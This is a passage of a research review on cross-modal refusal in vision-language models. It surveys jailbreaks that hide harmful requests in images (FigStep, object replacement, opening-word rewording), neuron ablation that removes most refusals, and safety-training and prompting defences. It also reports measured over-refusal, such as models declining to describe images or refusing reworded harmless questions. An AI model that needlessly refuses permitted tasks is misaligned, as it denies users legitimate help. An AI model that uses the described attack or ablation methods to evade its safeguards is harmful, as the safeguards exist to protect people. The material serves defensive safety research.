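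Earlier studies mostly describe images as weakening the safety mechanism. Li and colleagues cite work by Xiaohan Zou and others on how visual input distorts a model's safety-related activity. *Compositional Unalignment* (Lee, Shu and Xiong, 2026) summarises other research which found that the connector places image states outside the region where the language model's safety mechanism becomes active. These findings may be compatible with the shift towards refusal, because a state can move towards refusal along one direction and still be far from typical harmful requests along many others.

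Even when a difference is measurable, the model may not act on it. Lee and colleagues audited two safety-trained versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B and found that internal directions that identified harmful combinations of image and text almost perfectly did not control whether the model refused them.

Models also differ in how clearly refusal shows up as a direction. Gupta and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Safety Overrides Vision*, asked three models harmless questions about pictures, with and without an instruction to abstain when unsure. They measured how far the instruction moved the internal state along a refusal direction at each layer. Questions that the models then declined to answer separated clearly from the others in Qwen3-VL, moderately in LLaVA-1.6 and hardly at all in Phi-3-Vision. The pictures and questions stayed the same, so these shifts came from the wording of the instruction. This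 supports the framing account's claim that wording can move a model towards refusal, although declining to guess differs from refusing to help with harm.

### Disabling the neurons behind typed refusals

A direction summarises the model's state but doesn't identify the parts that produce it. Li and colleagues looked for individual neurons that cause refusal in the ten models they had tested with different kinds of image. A neuron here is a single number in one component of one layer, and each model has about a million candidates.

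Li and colleagues started with 900 harmful and 900 harmless typed requests. They used a simple classifier to pick out about 2,000 neurons per model whose activity differed between refused and answered requests. They then fixed each of the most promising neurons in turn at its average value for harmless requests and measured how much this lowered the probability that the answer would open with a refusal. They kept a neuron only if its effect stood out clearly from those of 300 control neurons.

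When the main neurons stop working, others can take over, so Li and colleagues ran the search three times, each time disabling the neurons they had already found. In Qwen2.5-VL, they found 76, 22 and 7 neurons in the three rounds. The total per model ranged from 48 to 130 and averaged 88, or less than 0.01% of all the neurons.

They then disabled each model's whole set and tested the model on the 472 harmful requests from their earlier comparison. The figures for typed requests are averages over that comparison's eight image conditions. The figures for pictures come from harmful pictures sent with the neutral query.

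| Model | Neurons disabled | Typed requests refused, before → after | Harmful pictures refused, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 105 | 84.8% → 12.8% | 62.1% → 37.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 48 | 93.0% → 6.0% | 56.3% → 30.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 92 | 98.3% → 87.2% | 89.2% → 74.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 73 | 97.0% → 70.0% | 88.7% → 63.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100 | 98.3% → 90.3% | 93.4% → 60.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 130 | 97.9% → 57.9% | 50.8% → 41.6% |
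| InternVL3.5-8B | 82 | 88.3% → 45.2% | 57.8% → 44.2% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 77 | 89.3% → 40.4% | 55.4% → 31.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 123 | 98.4% → 71.7% | 89.1% → 62.7% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 51 | 72.5% → 7.5% | 10.4% → 10.6% |

On average, refusals fell by 43 points for typed requests and 20 points for harmful pictures. The models could still do other tasks, and scores on a text-only exam changed by no more than 0.3 points in the seven models that Li and colleagues tested on it.

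Neurons identified using only typed requests also affect image refusals in every model except GLM-4.1V, which refused hardly any images to begin with. The strict token-channel account predicts instead that changing these neurons would leave image refusals unaffected.

The gap between 43 and 20 points exaggerates how much more the text neurons matter for typed requests than for pictures, because the models refused fewer pictures to begin with. Disabling these neurons removed 47% of the original refusals for typed requests and 30% for pictures. In four of the ten models, it removed a larger share for pictures. The clearest case is Qwen3.5-9B, where refusals fell by 8 points for typed requests and 33 points for pictures.

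The neurons may also have different functions in different models. The researchers searched for neurons that make an answer open with a stock refusal phrase, but a model can stop using such phrases and still decline. When they disabled these neurons in Qwen3.5-9B and gave it typed requests with no image, the drop in refusals as judged by GPT-4o was 9% of the drop found by counting stock phrases, so the model had mostly changed its wording. In Gemma 4, the two drops were almost equal, so disabling the neurons changed whether it refused. The table uses GPT-4o's judgments throughout.

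### The search for neurons that refuse pictures

Li and colleagues ran the same kind of search with 2,417 harmful pictures and as many harmless ones, each paired with the neutral query. They found between 0 and 9 neurons per model, even though this search covered one more component of each layer than the text search.

Disabling these neurons cut refusals of similar pictures by 3 to 40 percentage points. But on pictures from other sources, refusals rose by an average of 5 points in the eight models that had any such neurons, and Qwen3-VL-2B's refusal rate rose from 56% to 80%. Li and colleagues conclude that the neurons respond to features of the particular picture collection rather than to harm in general. They therefore didn't find the double dissociation that would be good evidence for a separate image check.

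The search doesn't rule out such a check, because it can find only neurons that have a noticeable effect individually. It found none in Gemma 4, even though the model refused more than 90% of the harmful pictures in the search, judging by stock phrases, and something in the model must produce those refusals. The search also found none in GLM-4.1V, but that model refused only 5.7% of the pictures, so there was little to find.

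Li and colleagues argue that the refusal signal for pictures is spread across many directions in the model's internal state. They found the directions that best separated harmful from harmless inputs, removed them, and measured how far stock-phrase refusals fell. In Qwen2.5-VL, removing five text directions cut refusals of typed requests by 5 points, and removing 100 cut them by only 7. For pictures, removing five directions cut refusals by 33 points, and removing 50 cut them by 53. Li and colleagues conclude that text safety takes up about five directions and visual safety at least 50.

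The figures for Qwen2.5-VL don't support this well. A cut of 5 points is very small, so the text directions may level off early because they barely control refusal. The picture result also depends on how much damage removing any directions would do. Removing 50 random directions cut picture refusals by 25 points, and the table subtracts this random effect from the measured one.

| Directions removed | Cut in picture refusals | Cut with random directions | Difference |
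|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 points | 5 points | 25 points |
| 5 | 33 points | 11 points | 22 points |
| 10 | 40 points | 13 points | 27 points |
| 50 | 53 points | 25 points | 28 points |
| 100 | 43 points | 16 points | 27 points |

Nearly all the effect beyond chance came from the first direction, which suggests a fairly concentrated signal. In three other Qwen models, the cut was also larger with 50 directions than with five, rising from 7 to 42 points in one case, but Li and colleagues report no random comparison for them. It is therefore still unclear whether refusal of harmful pictures depends on many directions or a few.

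### What the neuron study leaves open about lettering

About 86% of the harmful pictures in the search were real photographs, and most of the rest were generated images from HADES. A photograph of a weapon and a sentence about making one may share a topic, but the model has to recognise an object in one case and read words in the other. The search found no general neurons for harmful photographs, but that is weak evidence about how a model refuses harmful text in an image.

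Li and colleagues suggest that words in an image, once the model has read them, trigger the same refusal mechanism as typed text. This is plausible, because every model refused requests in plain lettering more often than harmful pictures when both came with the neutral query. But refusal rates alone can't show which neurons were responsible. The appendix gives refusal rates for three styles of lettering in undamaged models, but it has no separate result for lettering after the researchers disabled the text neurons. Lettering is included in the average for typed requests, but in those tests the model also received the harmful request as typed text, so it didn't need to read the image.

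### Harmful meaning without a refusal signal

Azulay and colleagues examined their object-replacement attack, in which a picture might show a banana in place of a bomb. They computed a refusal direction for Qwen3-VL-32B from text and measured its cosine similarity with the model's activations near the end of the input at every layer.

Harmful typed requests produced the strongest refusal signal in the late layers, and openly harmful images produced a moderate one. The signal was much weaker for the edited pictures and for a typed version of the attack that replaced harmful words in sentences.

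The moderate signal for harmful images matches the displaced-signal account's prediction if images weaken refusal. It also fits the tests by Li and colleagues, in which the same model refused fewer harmful pictures than typed requests. The disguise explains the low signals better than the channel does, because they occurred in text too. With five tries, the attack succeeded on 41.1% of requests in pictures and 39.0% of those in text.

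Azulay and colleagues also checked whether the harmful meaning survived the edit. They used the logit lens, which converts the state at an intermediate layer into the words the model would produce if it stopped there. They showed the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B 20 pictures of dangerous objects, along with edited copies, and asked it to describe the object in one word. With the edited pictures, words such as "bomb" remained likely in the middle and later layers, and the harmless word recovered only at the end. The harmless words were tied mainly to the replaced object, while the dangerous ones were often tied to its surroundings.

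They suggest that the model may check for harm before it finishes working out what the scene implies. The check would then detect only a banana, and the model would infer the bomb too late to refuse. This would explain the main difficulty for the shared-meaning account, which is that a model can interpret a request well enough to answer it but still fail to refuse it.

The evidence for this explanation is preliminary, as Azulay and colleagues acknowledge. They measured the refusal signal and the surviving meaning in different models doing different tasks, so they haven't shown both in the same answer. They also didn't compare the results with ordinary pictures of bananas. The refusal signal might be low just because the edited scene looked fairly harmless, and words like "bomb" could be somewhat likely for any odd object in a suitcase. The pictures contained objects rather than written requests,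 and the harmful meaning of a written request is available as soon as the model has read the words.

### One check, a shifted signal, or several contributors

These measurements are strong evidence against the strict token-channel account. A direction computed from typed requests can separate unsafe pictures from safe ones, and disabling neurons found with typed requests reduces refusals of pictures. With those neurons disabled, the models still refused 46% of harmful pictures on average, but they also still refused 49% of typed requests. Their remaining ability to refuse therefore wasn't specific to images, so it isn't good evidence of a separate image check.

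The displaced-signal account explains why refusals of typed requests and of pictures fell together, but its simplest version doesn't explain how much each fell. If images produce a weaker signal at a single check, damaging that check should remove picture refusals first. In six of the ten models, however, typed requests lost a larger share of their refusals. Several mechanisms probably contribute to refusal, and the neurons that Li and colleagues found probably matter more for text in some models and more for pictures in others.

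The account also needs evidence of a shift that predicts when models will refuse, and the results so far don't provide it. D'Incà and colleagues measured an offset that points towards refusal, even in models that rarely refuse pictures. Azulay and colleagues measured a weaker signal in a single model. Both results are consistent with some kind of displacement, but neither would let a developer predict which requests a model will fail to refuse.

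A more direct test would use plain lettering with the neutral query, since all ten models refused most of those requests. Li and colleagues already have the images and the list of neurons for each model. If disabling the text neurons reduced refusals of lettering as much as refusals of typed requests, both would very likely depend on the same check. Subtracting the average state for harmless lettering from the state for harmful lettering would then show whether images of words shift the refusal signal, weaken it or leave it unchanged.

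## Training experiments that try to extend refusal to images

Only the token-channel account predicts that extra safety training on typed requests will leave refusals of requests that arrive in images unchanged. Tests of such training have produced conflicting results. Experiments with image data show that models easily learn something narrower than their trainers intended.

### Training on typed text alone

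Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, trained two versions of LLaVA on typed text and then attacked them with images. They used unlearning, which makes a model less likely to produce particular outputs. Training minimises

loss = −0.5 × *L*(harmful answer) + *L*(refusal) + *D*(original model, new model)

where *L* is larger the less likely the model is to give that answer. The first term therefore makes harmful answers less likely and the second makes refusals more likely. The third keeps the model's answers to ordinary questions close to those of the original model.

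The training changed only the language backbone. For comparison, the researchers ran the same method on FigStep images. They also tried ordinary training on example refusals, using either FigStep or JailBreakV, a larger collection of attacks that includes some similar to FigStep. Three volunteers judged the answers without knowing which model had written them. The table shows the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers that were judged harmful. The Jailbreak in Pieces attack shows dangerous objects and asks about "the objects in the image" without naming them.

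| Training | Typed requests | FigStep | Jailbreak in Pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 53.8% | 92.0% |
| Unlearning, typed text | 1.9% | 5.7% | 7.7% |
| Unlearning, FigStep images | 5.2% | 4.6% | 16.2% |
| Example refusals, FigStep images | 26.9% | 30.8% | 32.7% |
| Example refusals, JailBreakV | 4.0% | 16.5% | 19.2% |

Unlearning on typed text cut the success rate of the FigStep attack from 53.8% to 5.7%, although the training used no images. The training took 2.2 hours on one GPU, compared with about 14 hours for the versions that used images. The model's accuracy on ordinary questions about pictures hardly changed, going from 68.2% to 68.5%, but a score for how much people would like its typed answers fell from 0.49 to 0.31. Chakraborty and colleagues did not report how often the model refused harmless requests that sound harmful.

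Each volunteer judged only 252 answers in total, so each figure in the table is based on about 17 answers on average. That is enough to show a drop from 53.8% to 5.7%, but not to rank methods that differ by a few points. An automatic judge found a similar drop on a test subset of JailBreakV, from 37.5% to 1.8%.

The result is also weaker evidence against the token-channel account than it first appears. Chakraborty and colleagues argue that unlearning teaches a model to turn away from harm even after it has begun a harmful answer. In one published example, the unlearned model copied a heading about fake passports from a FigStep image, said that making them is illegal, and declined to continue. Copying the heading had put the request in its context as text tokens, so the model could have recognised the harm in its own words rather than in the image.

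Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, got nearly the opposite result with the same LLaVA model. They trained it on typed examples of safe behaviour, mixed with 5,000 ordinary examples from LLaVA's training data. The share of plain harmful requests it answered in a typed test fell from 6.5% to zero, but the share of FigStep requests it answered fell only from 90.4% to 87.0%.

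That result seems to match the token-channel account's prediction, but another doesn't. The trained model answered 85.1% of typed harmful instructions that came with a harmless picture, barely less than the original 87.5%. Those instructions arrived as tokens, so a check on typed text should have caught them.

The mix of training data may explain this. The refusal examples never came with a picture, while most of the ordinary LLaVA examples did, and the correct response to those was always to answer. A model could do well on this mixture by learning to refuse only when there is no picture. Chakraborty and colleagues trained without any pictures, so their model had no such pattern to learn. Nobody has tested this explanation, though repeating Zong's experiment with text-only ordinary examples would be enough. The difference in training method could also matter.

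Refusal can also depend on particular words, even when the request arrives as text. *Modal Aphasia* (2025) describes an experiment on Janus-Pro, a model that generates both text and images. The researchers first taught it that a rare expression meant "feet", then trained it to refuse requests for pictures of feet, using 110 such requests and 110 harmless ones. In all but one of the training runs, the model never refused requests that used the rare expression, although it had learned to draw feet in response to them. The experiment tested generating images rather than reading them, but it shows that a model can learn two names for something and learn to refuse only one.

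### Matching images to their captions

If images weaken or shift the refusal signal, bringing the internal states for images closer to those for text should restore some refusals without training on refusals. Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested this with photographs. They first collected 20,531 harmful pictures, had a model caption them, and asked three models to describe the harmful content from either the picture or the caption. When the subject was guns, LLaVA-1.6 avoided a harmful description for 51.9% of the captions but only 2.0% of the pictures.

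They then trained a new model on LLaVA's usual data, about 1.2 million images, with an extra term in the loss. For each image, a search program finds a loosely related piece of text, and the model receives both. At every layer of the backbone, the extra term is

−cos(**i**, **c**) + ln(1 + exp(cos(**r**, **c**) − cos(**i**, **c**)))

where **i**, **c** and **r** are the average states for the image, its caption and the related text. The first part rewards the model for moving the image towards its caption. The second is large when the image is further from the caption than the related text is. If cos(**r**, **c**) is 0.7 and cos(**i**, **c**) rises from 0.4 to 0.8, the whole term falls from 0.45 to −0.16.

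The training included no examples of refusing pictures, but the model still avoided a harmful description 21% of the time, averaged over seven kinds of harmful picture. LLaVA-1.6, which has the same backbone, did so 1% of the time. The backbone alone did so 34% of the time when given captions, so the method recovered over half of the backbone's rate with text. Scores on general visual tasks stayed about the same.

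This supports the displaced-signal account, but the model also receives the related text when it is tested, and Xu and colleagues had added 5,000 harmful texts to the collection that the search program draws on. A picture of a gun could therefore lead the program to retrieve a harmful sentence as typed text, which the backbone might refuse as it normally refuses harmful text. Their model still did better than LLaVA-1.5 without the related text, so the retrieved text can't explain all of the improvement. They did not test text in images or harmless pictures of similar objects. D'Incà and colleagues also got refusals to carry over from text to pictures, by steering a model instead of training it.

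Xu's team compared their method with a model that averaged 13%. They describe that model as using textual unlearning but call it "Unlearn-FigS", Chakraborty's name for the version trained on FigStep images, so the comparison probably doesn't repeat the text-only experiment.

*ShieldCLIP* (2026) applies a related idea earlier, to the encoders that turn images and text into vectors. It moves the vector of an unsafe item towards that of a safe counterpart and leaves the vectors of safe items roughly where they were. This may suit image search, but it is a doubtful way to teach refusal. If a chatbot's encoder gives a harmful request a vector close to that of a harmless one, the backbone has less evidence that it should refuse.

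### Training on harmful images

Zong and colleagues investigated why LLaVA was unsafe and found that training it to process images had also weakened its refusals of typed requests. In a test of typed harmful requests, LLaVA answered 26.5%, while Vicuna, the language model it was built on, answered 9.5%. An automatic filter flagged 247 harmful examples in LLaVA's training data, but retraining without them lowered the rate only to 22.5%.

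VLGuard is a safety training set of about 3,000 example questions and answers based on 2,000 images. Each of the 1,023 harmless images has a harmless question and a harmful one, and each of the 977 harmful images has one question that the model should decline. The researchers either mixed this set into LLaVA's normal training, where it made up 0.3% of the data in one stage, or used it with 5,000 ordinary examples in a short extra round of training.

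After the extra round of training, FigStep's success rate on LLaVA-1.5-7B fell from 90.4% to 0%. Each request got one answer, which was scored by searching for stock refusal phrases. The rate also fell to 0% on the larger LLaVA and to 2% on MiniGPT-v2. None of the models had trained on FigStep, but their training images included memes and advertisements, which usually contain words.

The ordinary examples were needed to limit unnecessary refusals. After training on VLGuard alone, the model refused 58.4% of harmless typed questions that sound harmful, up from 8.8%. Adding the 5,000 ordinary examples lowered this to 19.2%, below the Vicuna backbone's 26.0%. Average scores on visual tasks did not fall. *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that VLGuard training made InternVL2-8B too defensive and noticeably less helpful, while LLaVA stayed helpful because the added examples matched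 its original training data.

Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) found in *Safety Mirage* that the model had partly learned to rely on a request's opening word, so the fall from 90.4% to 0% may overstate how well it had learned to refuse harmful requests in a new format. More than 80% of VLGuard's harmless questions begin with "what", while only harmful ones begin with "share". The researchers reworded harmful requests to begin with "What" and harmless ones to begin with "Share", leaving the images unchanged.

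The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5-7B before and after the rewording. After rewording, each attack was tried three times and each harmless question once. The last two rows show the results of two unlearning methods, NPO and RMU, applied to the same VLGuard data. NPO makes the original model's answers to harmful requests less likely, and RMU scrambles the internal state that harmful material produces.

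| Training | Harmful answers, FigStep | Harmful answers, VLGuard | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% → 86% | 64.3% → 90.3% | 0.4% → 0.4% |
| VLGuard, mixed in | 0% → 20% | 0.2% → 55.0% | 4.5% → 91.8% |
| VLGuard, extra round | 0% → 28% | 0.2% → 46.8% | 2.7% → 90.8% |
| VLGuard, unlearning (NPO) | 6% → 12% | 2.5% → 12.9% | 2.5% → 11.7% |
| VLGuard, unlearning (RMU) | 4% → 10% | 1.3% → 10.2% | 1.3% → 7.6% |

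The extra tries account for little of the increase on VLGuard's own questions. Rewordings that did not begin with "What" rarely worked, and a single try with "What" succeeded about a quarter of the time on the model with VLGuard mixed in. Extra tries also don't explain why refusals of harmless questions rose from 4.5% to 91.8%, because each question was reworded only once.

The FigStep column matters most for text in images because its attacks put the harmful request in the picture. Rewording only the innocent typed instruction brought back harmful answers to 20% or 28% of requests. The model's refusals therefore depended partly on the typed instruction, but not entirely, since the untrained model gave harmful answers to 86% of the same reworded attacks.

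Unlearning held up better in these tests and lowered accuracy on ordinary questions about pictures by about 1 point. But much of its success came without refusals. On VLGuard's harmful questions, the RMU version refused 4.8% of the time and gave an irrelevant answer 94.0% of the time. The judge counted vague, badly written and nonsensical replies as irrelevant. This would not satisfy a developer who wants a model to recognise a harmful request and decline it politely.

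### Larger and newer image sets

Later datasets are larger and try to make the picture matter more. In 2025, *Safe RLHF-V* introduced BeaverTails-V, which has about 30,000 preference pairs in 20 categories of harm. Its developers took harmful pictures from the web and had a model write questions about them. For each pair of answers, they recorded separately which was safer and which was more helpful, so a curt refusal could be marked as safer but less helpful than the other answer.

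Qwen2-VL-7B gave harmful answers to 3.6% of BeaverTails-V questions without the picture and 27.6% with it. This increase was 24 points, compared with 7 in the older SPA-VL set. The training method tries to make answers as helpful as possible while keeping measured harm below a limit, using a penalty that grows when answers exceed the limit and shrinks when they stay below it. The developers report that this improved safety by 34.2% and helpfulness by 34.3%, so the two goals need not conflict. These overall figures don't show how the model handles requests written in images.

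HoliSafe, a dataset from 2026, labels the picture, the typed text and their combination separately. *Reading, Not Manipulating* (2026) lists its five categories. In one, the picture, the text and the combination are all safe. In another, the picture and the text are each harmless but dangerous together, as when someone asks how to use an ordinary object in a way that would hurt somebody. In the other three, the picture, the text or both are harmful. In principle, this design should force a model to consider both the picture and the text.

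In practice, the typed text alone reveals much about whether a case is labeled dangerous. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) reports a test of 14 models on the two categories in which the picture and text are each harmless. Given only the text, the best model ranked a random dangerous combination above a random safe one 91.4% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Seven of the models did better without the picture than with it. Even among cases that share the same picture, the typed request predicted the label about as well as the full scene did.

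The study shows that a model trained on HoliSafe could learn to judge most of these cases by their wording, much as the VLGuard models relied partly on opening words. It tested existing models, so it doesn't show what a model would actually learn from HoliSafe. But because wording alone could be enough, a fall in attack success on HoliSafe's own test questions would be weak evidence that the model had learned to combine images with text.

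### From one image format to another

The best test of image training is a format that the model has never seen. FigStep was a partial test of this kind for models trained on VLGuard, since its numbered lists were new to them. Chen and colleagues also added noise, blur and colour changes to VLGuard's images, which hardly affected harmful answers or refusals. Neither result rules out a shortcut, because a model could reach 0% on FigStep by refusing every picture of a numbered list, and nobody tested the VLGuard models on harmless lists in the same style.

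Chakraborty and colleagues tested transfer in the other direction, from images of text to pictures of objects. Training on example refusals of FigStep images barely helped according to an automatic judge, which counted 61.1% of Jailbreak in Pieces attacks as successful, down from 75.7%. The volunteers found a much larger drop, from 92.0% to 32.7%. This disagreement makes it hard to say how much the training transferred.

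Another, simpler reason to doubt this comparison is that the model still gave harmful answers to 30.8% of the FigStep attacks, although it was trained on FigStep. A model that had merely memorised the format should have refused nearly all of them. Zong and colleagues reduced the rate of harmful answers to 0% in the same LLaVA model without training it on any FigStep images. The weak result may therefore reflect too little training, or the wrong settings, more than a limit of training on example refusals.

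Two newer studies test on datasets that were not used for training. *Reading, Not Manipulating* describes a detector trained on HoliSafe and tested partly on pictures from two other sources. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) describes training on BeaverTails-V and testing on 5,040 examples from MM-SafetyBench, including TYPO attacks, which put text in the image. This is better than testing on the training source, but a new dataset may still use the same image formats. A single MM-SafetyBench score would also combine results for images of text and generated pictures, so it would not show how well the model handles text alone.

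None of these experiments trained a model on plain lettering and then tested it on flowcharts, ciphers or handwriting. Refusal might not carry over to those formats, since some models that resisted FigStep still answered requests in flowcharts. A developer who reduces FigStep's success rate to zero by training on it may still have a model that answers harmful requests in other formats.

### When harmful lettering is only something to describe

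A model trained to refuse harmful words in images may also refuse legitimate requests if it learns to react to the words regardless of what the user wants. A moderator might need a description of a threatening note, and a blind user might want to know what a poster says. Ren, Nakov and Naseem (2025) measured such refusals in *DUAL-Bench* by giving 18 models pictures of written instructions with the request "Describe the image."

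The researchers used 1,200 harmful instructions from 12 categories. They paired each with a harmless version that kept the sentence structure but replaced the harmful words. For example, "How to make a bomb?" might become "How to make a cake?" The table shows how often some of the models refused to describe harmful and harmless pictures. The last column shows how often a model described a harmful picture and warned about its content. The researchers call this safe completion and regard it as the ideal response.

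| Model | Harmless lettering refused | Harmful lettering refused | Safe completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.6% | 70.4% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.2% | 58.8% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 | 0.0% | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.1% | 14.5% | 12.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0% | 13.9% | 3.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 12.7% | 70.3% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.5% | 20.9% | 2.8% |
| Pixtral 12B | 0.1% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

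GPT-4.1's two refusal rates differ by 70 points, although the task and the style of lettering were the same, so the model must have been reacting to the meaning of the words in the image. This is more evidence that words in an image can trigger refusal, but here they triggered it when the user had asked only for a description.

The refusal rates for the more permissive models are harder to interpret because, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge, their label for refusals partly overlaps with safe completion. For GPT-5 nano, Pixtral and GPT-5, the refusal and safe-completion rates are so close that most of the "refusals" could have been descriptions with a warning. GPT-4.1 almost never gave such answers, so its refusals are more likely to be real.

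It is also not obvious that a model has failed if it only copies out a harmful question, since the user already has the picture and the question contains no instructions for causing harm. Ren and colleagues think that repeating harmful words can do some damage, though less than carrying out the request would. Their low figures for safe completion therefore depend on a strict standard, but GPT-4.1's 70.4% is a problem by almost any standard.

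Some of the refusals came from confusion about the task. In one case, GPT-4.1 treated the words in the picture as the user's instruction and ignored the request to describe the picture. Training that gives image text more weight could make this mistake more common. Small visual changes also affected refusals, such as a noisy background that raised GPT-4.1's refusal rate for harmful text in images from 70% to 82%, even though the words stayed readable.

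The benchmark compares finished models, so it can't show which part of their training caused the refusals. GPT-5 refused far less than GPT-4.1, but OpenAI may have changed many things between them. A developer could run the same test before and after image safety training to see whether the model also becomes more likely to refuse to describe a picture. A drop in FigStep's success rate would be less impressive if those refusals rose by 70 points.

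### A proposal for training on matched pairs

The failures above suggest what a better training set would contain. No study has tested the whole combination, so the following is a proposal.

The set would start with twins, such as a request for help to kill a neighbour and a request for help to kill a frozen program. Each twin would appear in seven forms:

- as a typed question, and as a typed list to complete
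- as the same question and the same list in an image
- as the typed question and the typed list beside a blank or irrelevant image
- in an image that the user only wants described

The model should refuse the harmful twin in the first six forms and describe the picture in the seventh. It should help with the harmless twin in all seven. A thousand pairs of twins would give 14,000 examples, about five times as many as VLGuard but far fewer than BeaverTails-V's 30,000 preference pairs. Developers could produce most of them with a script. Ren and colleagues have already rendered 32,062 harmful instructions and as many harmless twins, and developers could use the tests by Li and colleagues as a template for combining lettering, blank images and different tasks.

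Each form blocks a particular shortcut. The harmless counterparts keep the model from learning to refuse every image that contains text, and the lists keep it from learning to refuse only direct questions. The blank images are included because Zhang and colleagues found that an empty picture can change how often a model refuses. They would also have blocked a shortcut that may have spoiled Zong's text-only experiment, in which the model could use the presence of a picture to decide whether to answer.

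The typed instruction beside an image must be the same for the harmful twin and the harmless one. Otherwise the model can learn from the instruction and ignore the image, as it could with HoliSafe. A developer can check for this by hiding the images and having a model guess which twin is harmful, which it should get right only half the time. In the typed versions, each opening word, such as "what" or "share", should also be as common in harmful requests as in harmless ones.

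Training could then add a penalty when the model treats the two channels differently. If *p* is the probability of a response *y*, the penalty for one pair is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

*D* = Σ *p*(*y* | text) × ln[*p*(*y* | text) / *p*(*y* | image)]

The sum covers all possible responses. Suppose there are only two, refusing and answering, and the model refuses a harmful request 95% of the time when it is typed but 40% of the time when it is in an image. Then

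*D* = 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.40) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.60) = 0.82 − 0.12 = 0.70

If training raises the refusal rate for the image to 90%, *D* falls to 0.02. If both rates are 95%, it is zero.

But *D* is also zero if the model refuses 5% of the time in both channels. The penalty measures only agreement, so a model can satisfy it perfectly by answering every harmful request or by refusing every harmless one. It could even make a safe model worse, since lowering the refusal rate for typed requests to 40% removes the penalty just as well as raising the rate for images. The training therefore has to reward the correct response as well:

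loss = −ln *p*(correct | text) − ln *p*(correct | image) + λ*D*

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. With λ at 1, the three cases for a harmful request look like this:

| Refuses typed | Refuses in image | Loss for wrong responses | *D* | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40% | 0.97 | 0.70 | 1.67 |
| 95% | 95% | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 5% | 5% | 5.99 | 0 | 5.99 |

The penalty is the same in the last two rows, but the total loss is much lower for the model that refuses. The correct response to the harmless twin is to answer it, so a model that refuses it 95% of the time in both channels gets the loss of 5.99.

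A response is many tokens long, so the penalty would be calculated one token at a time. The model would process the typed request and the image separately, each followed by the same partial answer, and the penalty would compare the two sets of probabilities for the next token. For a harmful request, much of the difference would probably come in the first few words, where a refusal and an answer diverge.

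The penalty may add little if every example has a correct response, because the first two terms of the loss already push the model towards refusing in both channels. It would be more useful for unlabelled pairs, or for borderline requests where the right response is uncertain but should not depend on the channel. In those cases the model would carry over its behaviour on typed requests to images, including any mistakes. An experiment should therefore compare training with correct responses alone, the penalty alone, and both.

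The closest evidence that refusal training could extend to images comes from mathematics. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on its own typed solutions, without a divergence penalty, and nearly closed the gap between typed and drawn problems. Nobody has tried the equivalent with refusals, but the result suggests that a few thousand pairs can be enough to transfer a behavior from text to images.

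The test set should use formats that the training left out. If the model is trained on plain lettering and posters, the researchers should test it on handwriting, flowcharts and visual ciphers. They should pair each harmful request with a similar harmless one in every format, and allow the same number of tries as for typed requests. They should check separately that the model can read each format. If the model refuses more harmful requests in the new formats and still answers the harmless ones, it has probably learned to respond to what the text means. If refusals rise only for lettering and posters, it has learned to refuse only in those two formats.

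## Fixes that leave the model's weights unchanged

Companies can make a vision-language model safer without further training by converting images to text, adding instructions, or filtering requests and answers. These fixes don't need access to the model's internal states, unlike the steering with text refusal directions that D'Incà and colleagues tried. They also give clues about why refusals fail. If a model starts refusing requests in images when only its instructions change, its weights already held what it needed to refuse.

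### Turning the image into text

*Eyes Closed, Safety On* (Gou, Chen et al., 2024) introduced a method called ECSO. The model first answers the request as usual, then judges whether its answer is harmful. If it judges the answer harmless, the user gets that answer. Otherwise, the model describes the image with the user's question in mind, then answers again using the description instead of the image. The prompt for this second answer also asks for a "HARMLESS and ETHICAL" answer.

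On eight topics from MM-SafetyBench, when harmful phrases appeared as text in the image, 48.1% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers were harmless without ECSO and 90.3% were harmless with it. When the requests were typed, 81.9% of the answers were harmless. (The ECSO paper prints an average of 31.7% without ECSO, but its figures for the eight topics average 48.1%, which also matches the 42.2-point gain it reports.)

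ECSO therefore did better than typed text, which conversion alone can't explain. Gou and colleagues credit the extra words in the final prompt. Another of their tests suggests that removing the image was a fairly small part of the benefit. On typed harmful requests paired with harmless photographs, about 20% of LLaVA's answers were harmless without ECSO, 91.8% with it, and 85.6% with it when the model could still see the image in the last step. Leaving the image in caused a larger drop when the image itself contained the harmful content.

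The results for the same requests are hard to explain with the token-channel account, as were those for the typed instructions that Zong and colleagues paired with harmless pictures. Gou and colleagues tested five models, and almost all of each model's answers were harmless when the typed requests came alone. When a photograph came with the request, the harmless share fell to about 20% for four of the models. The idea that a photograph weakens the refusal signal explains this drop better.

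LLaVA also correctly classified more than 95% of 1,000 finished answers as safe or unsafe, whether or not it could see the image. So it could recognise harm in answers that it had still written. Those answers were typed text, though, so this doesn't show that it could recognise the same harm in an image.

ECSO did much worse in a later test. *DefenSee* (Wang, Fok and Thing, 2025) reports that it reduced the success of lettering attacks only from 45.8% to 41.5% on MiniGPT-4 and from 39.8% to 36.0% on a LLaVA model. The test covered all 13 topics in MM-SafetyBench, including legal, financial and health advice. Gou and colleagues had left out five of these topics, which make up 42% of the requests, because even text-only models handled them poorly. If a model doesn't flag its financial advice as unsafe, ECSO never reaches the conversion step, which probably explains part of the difference.

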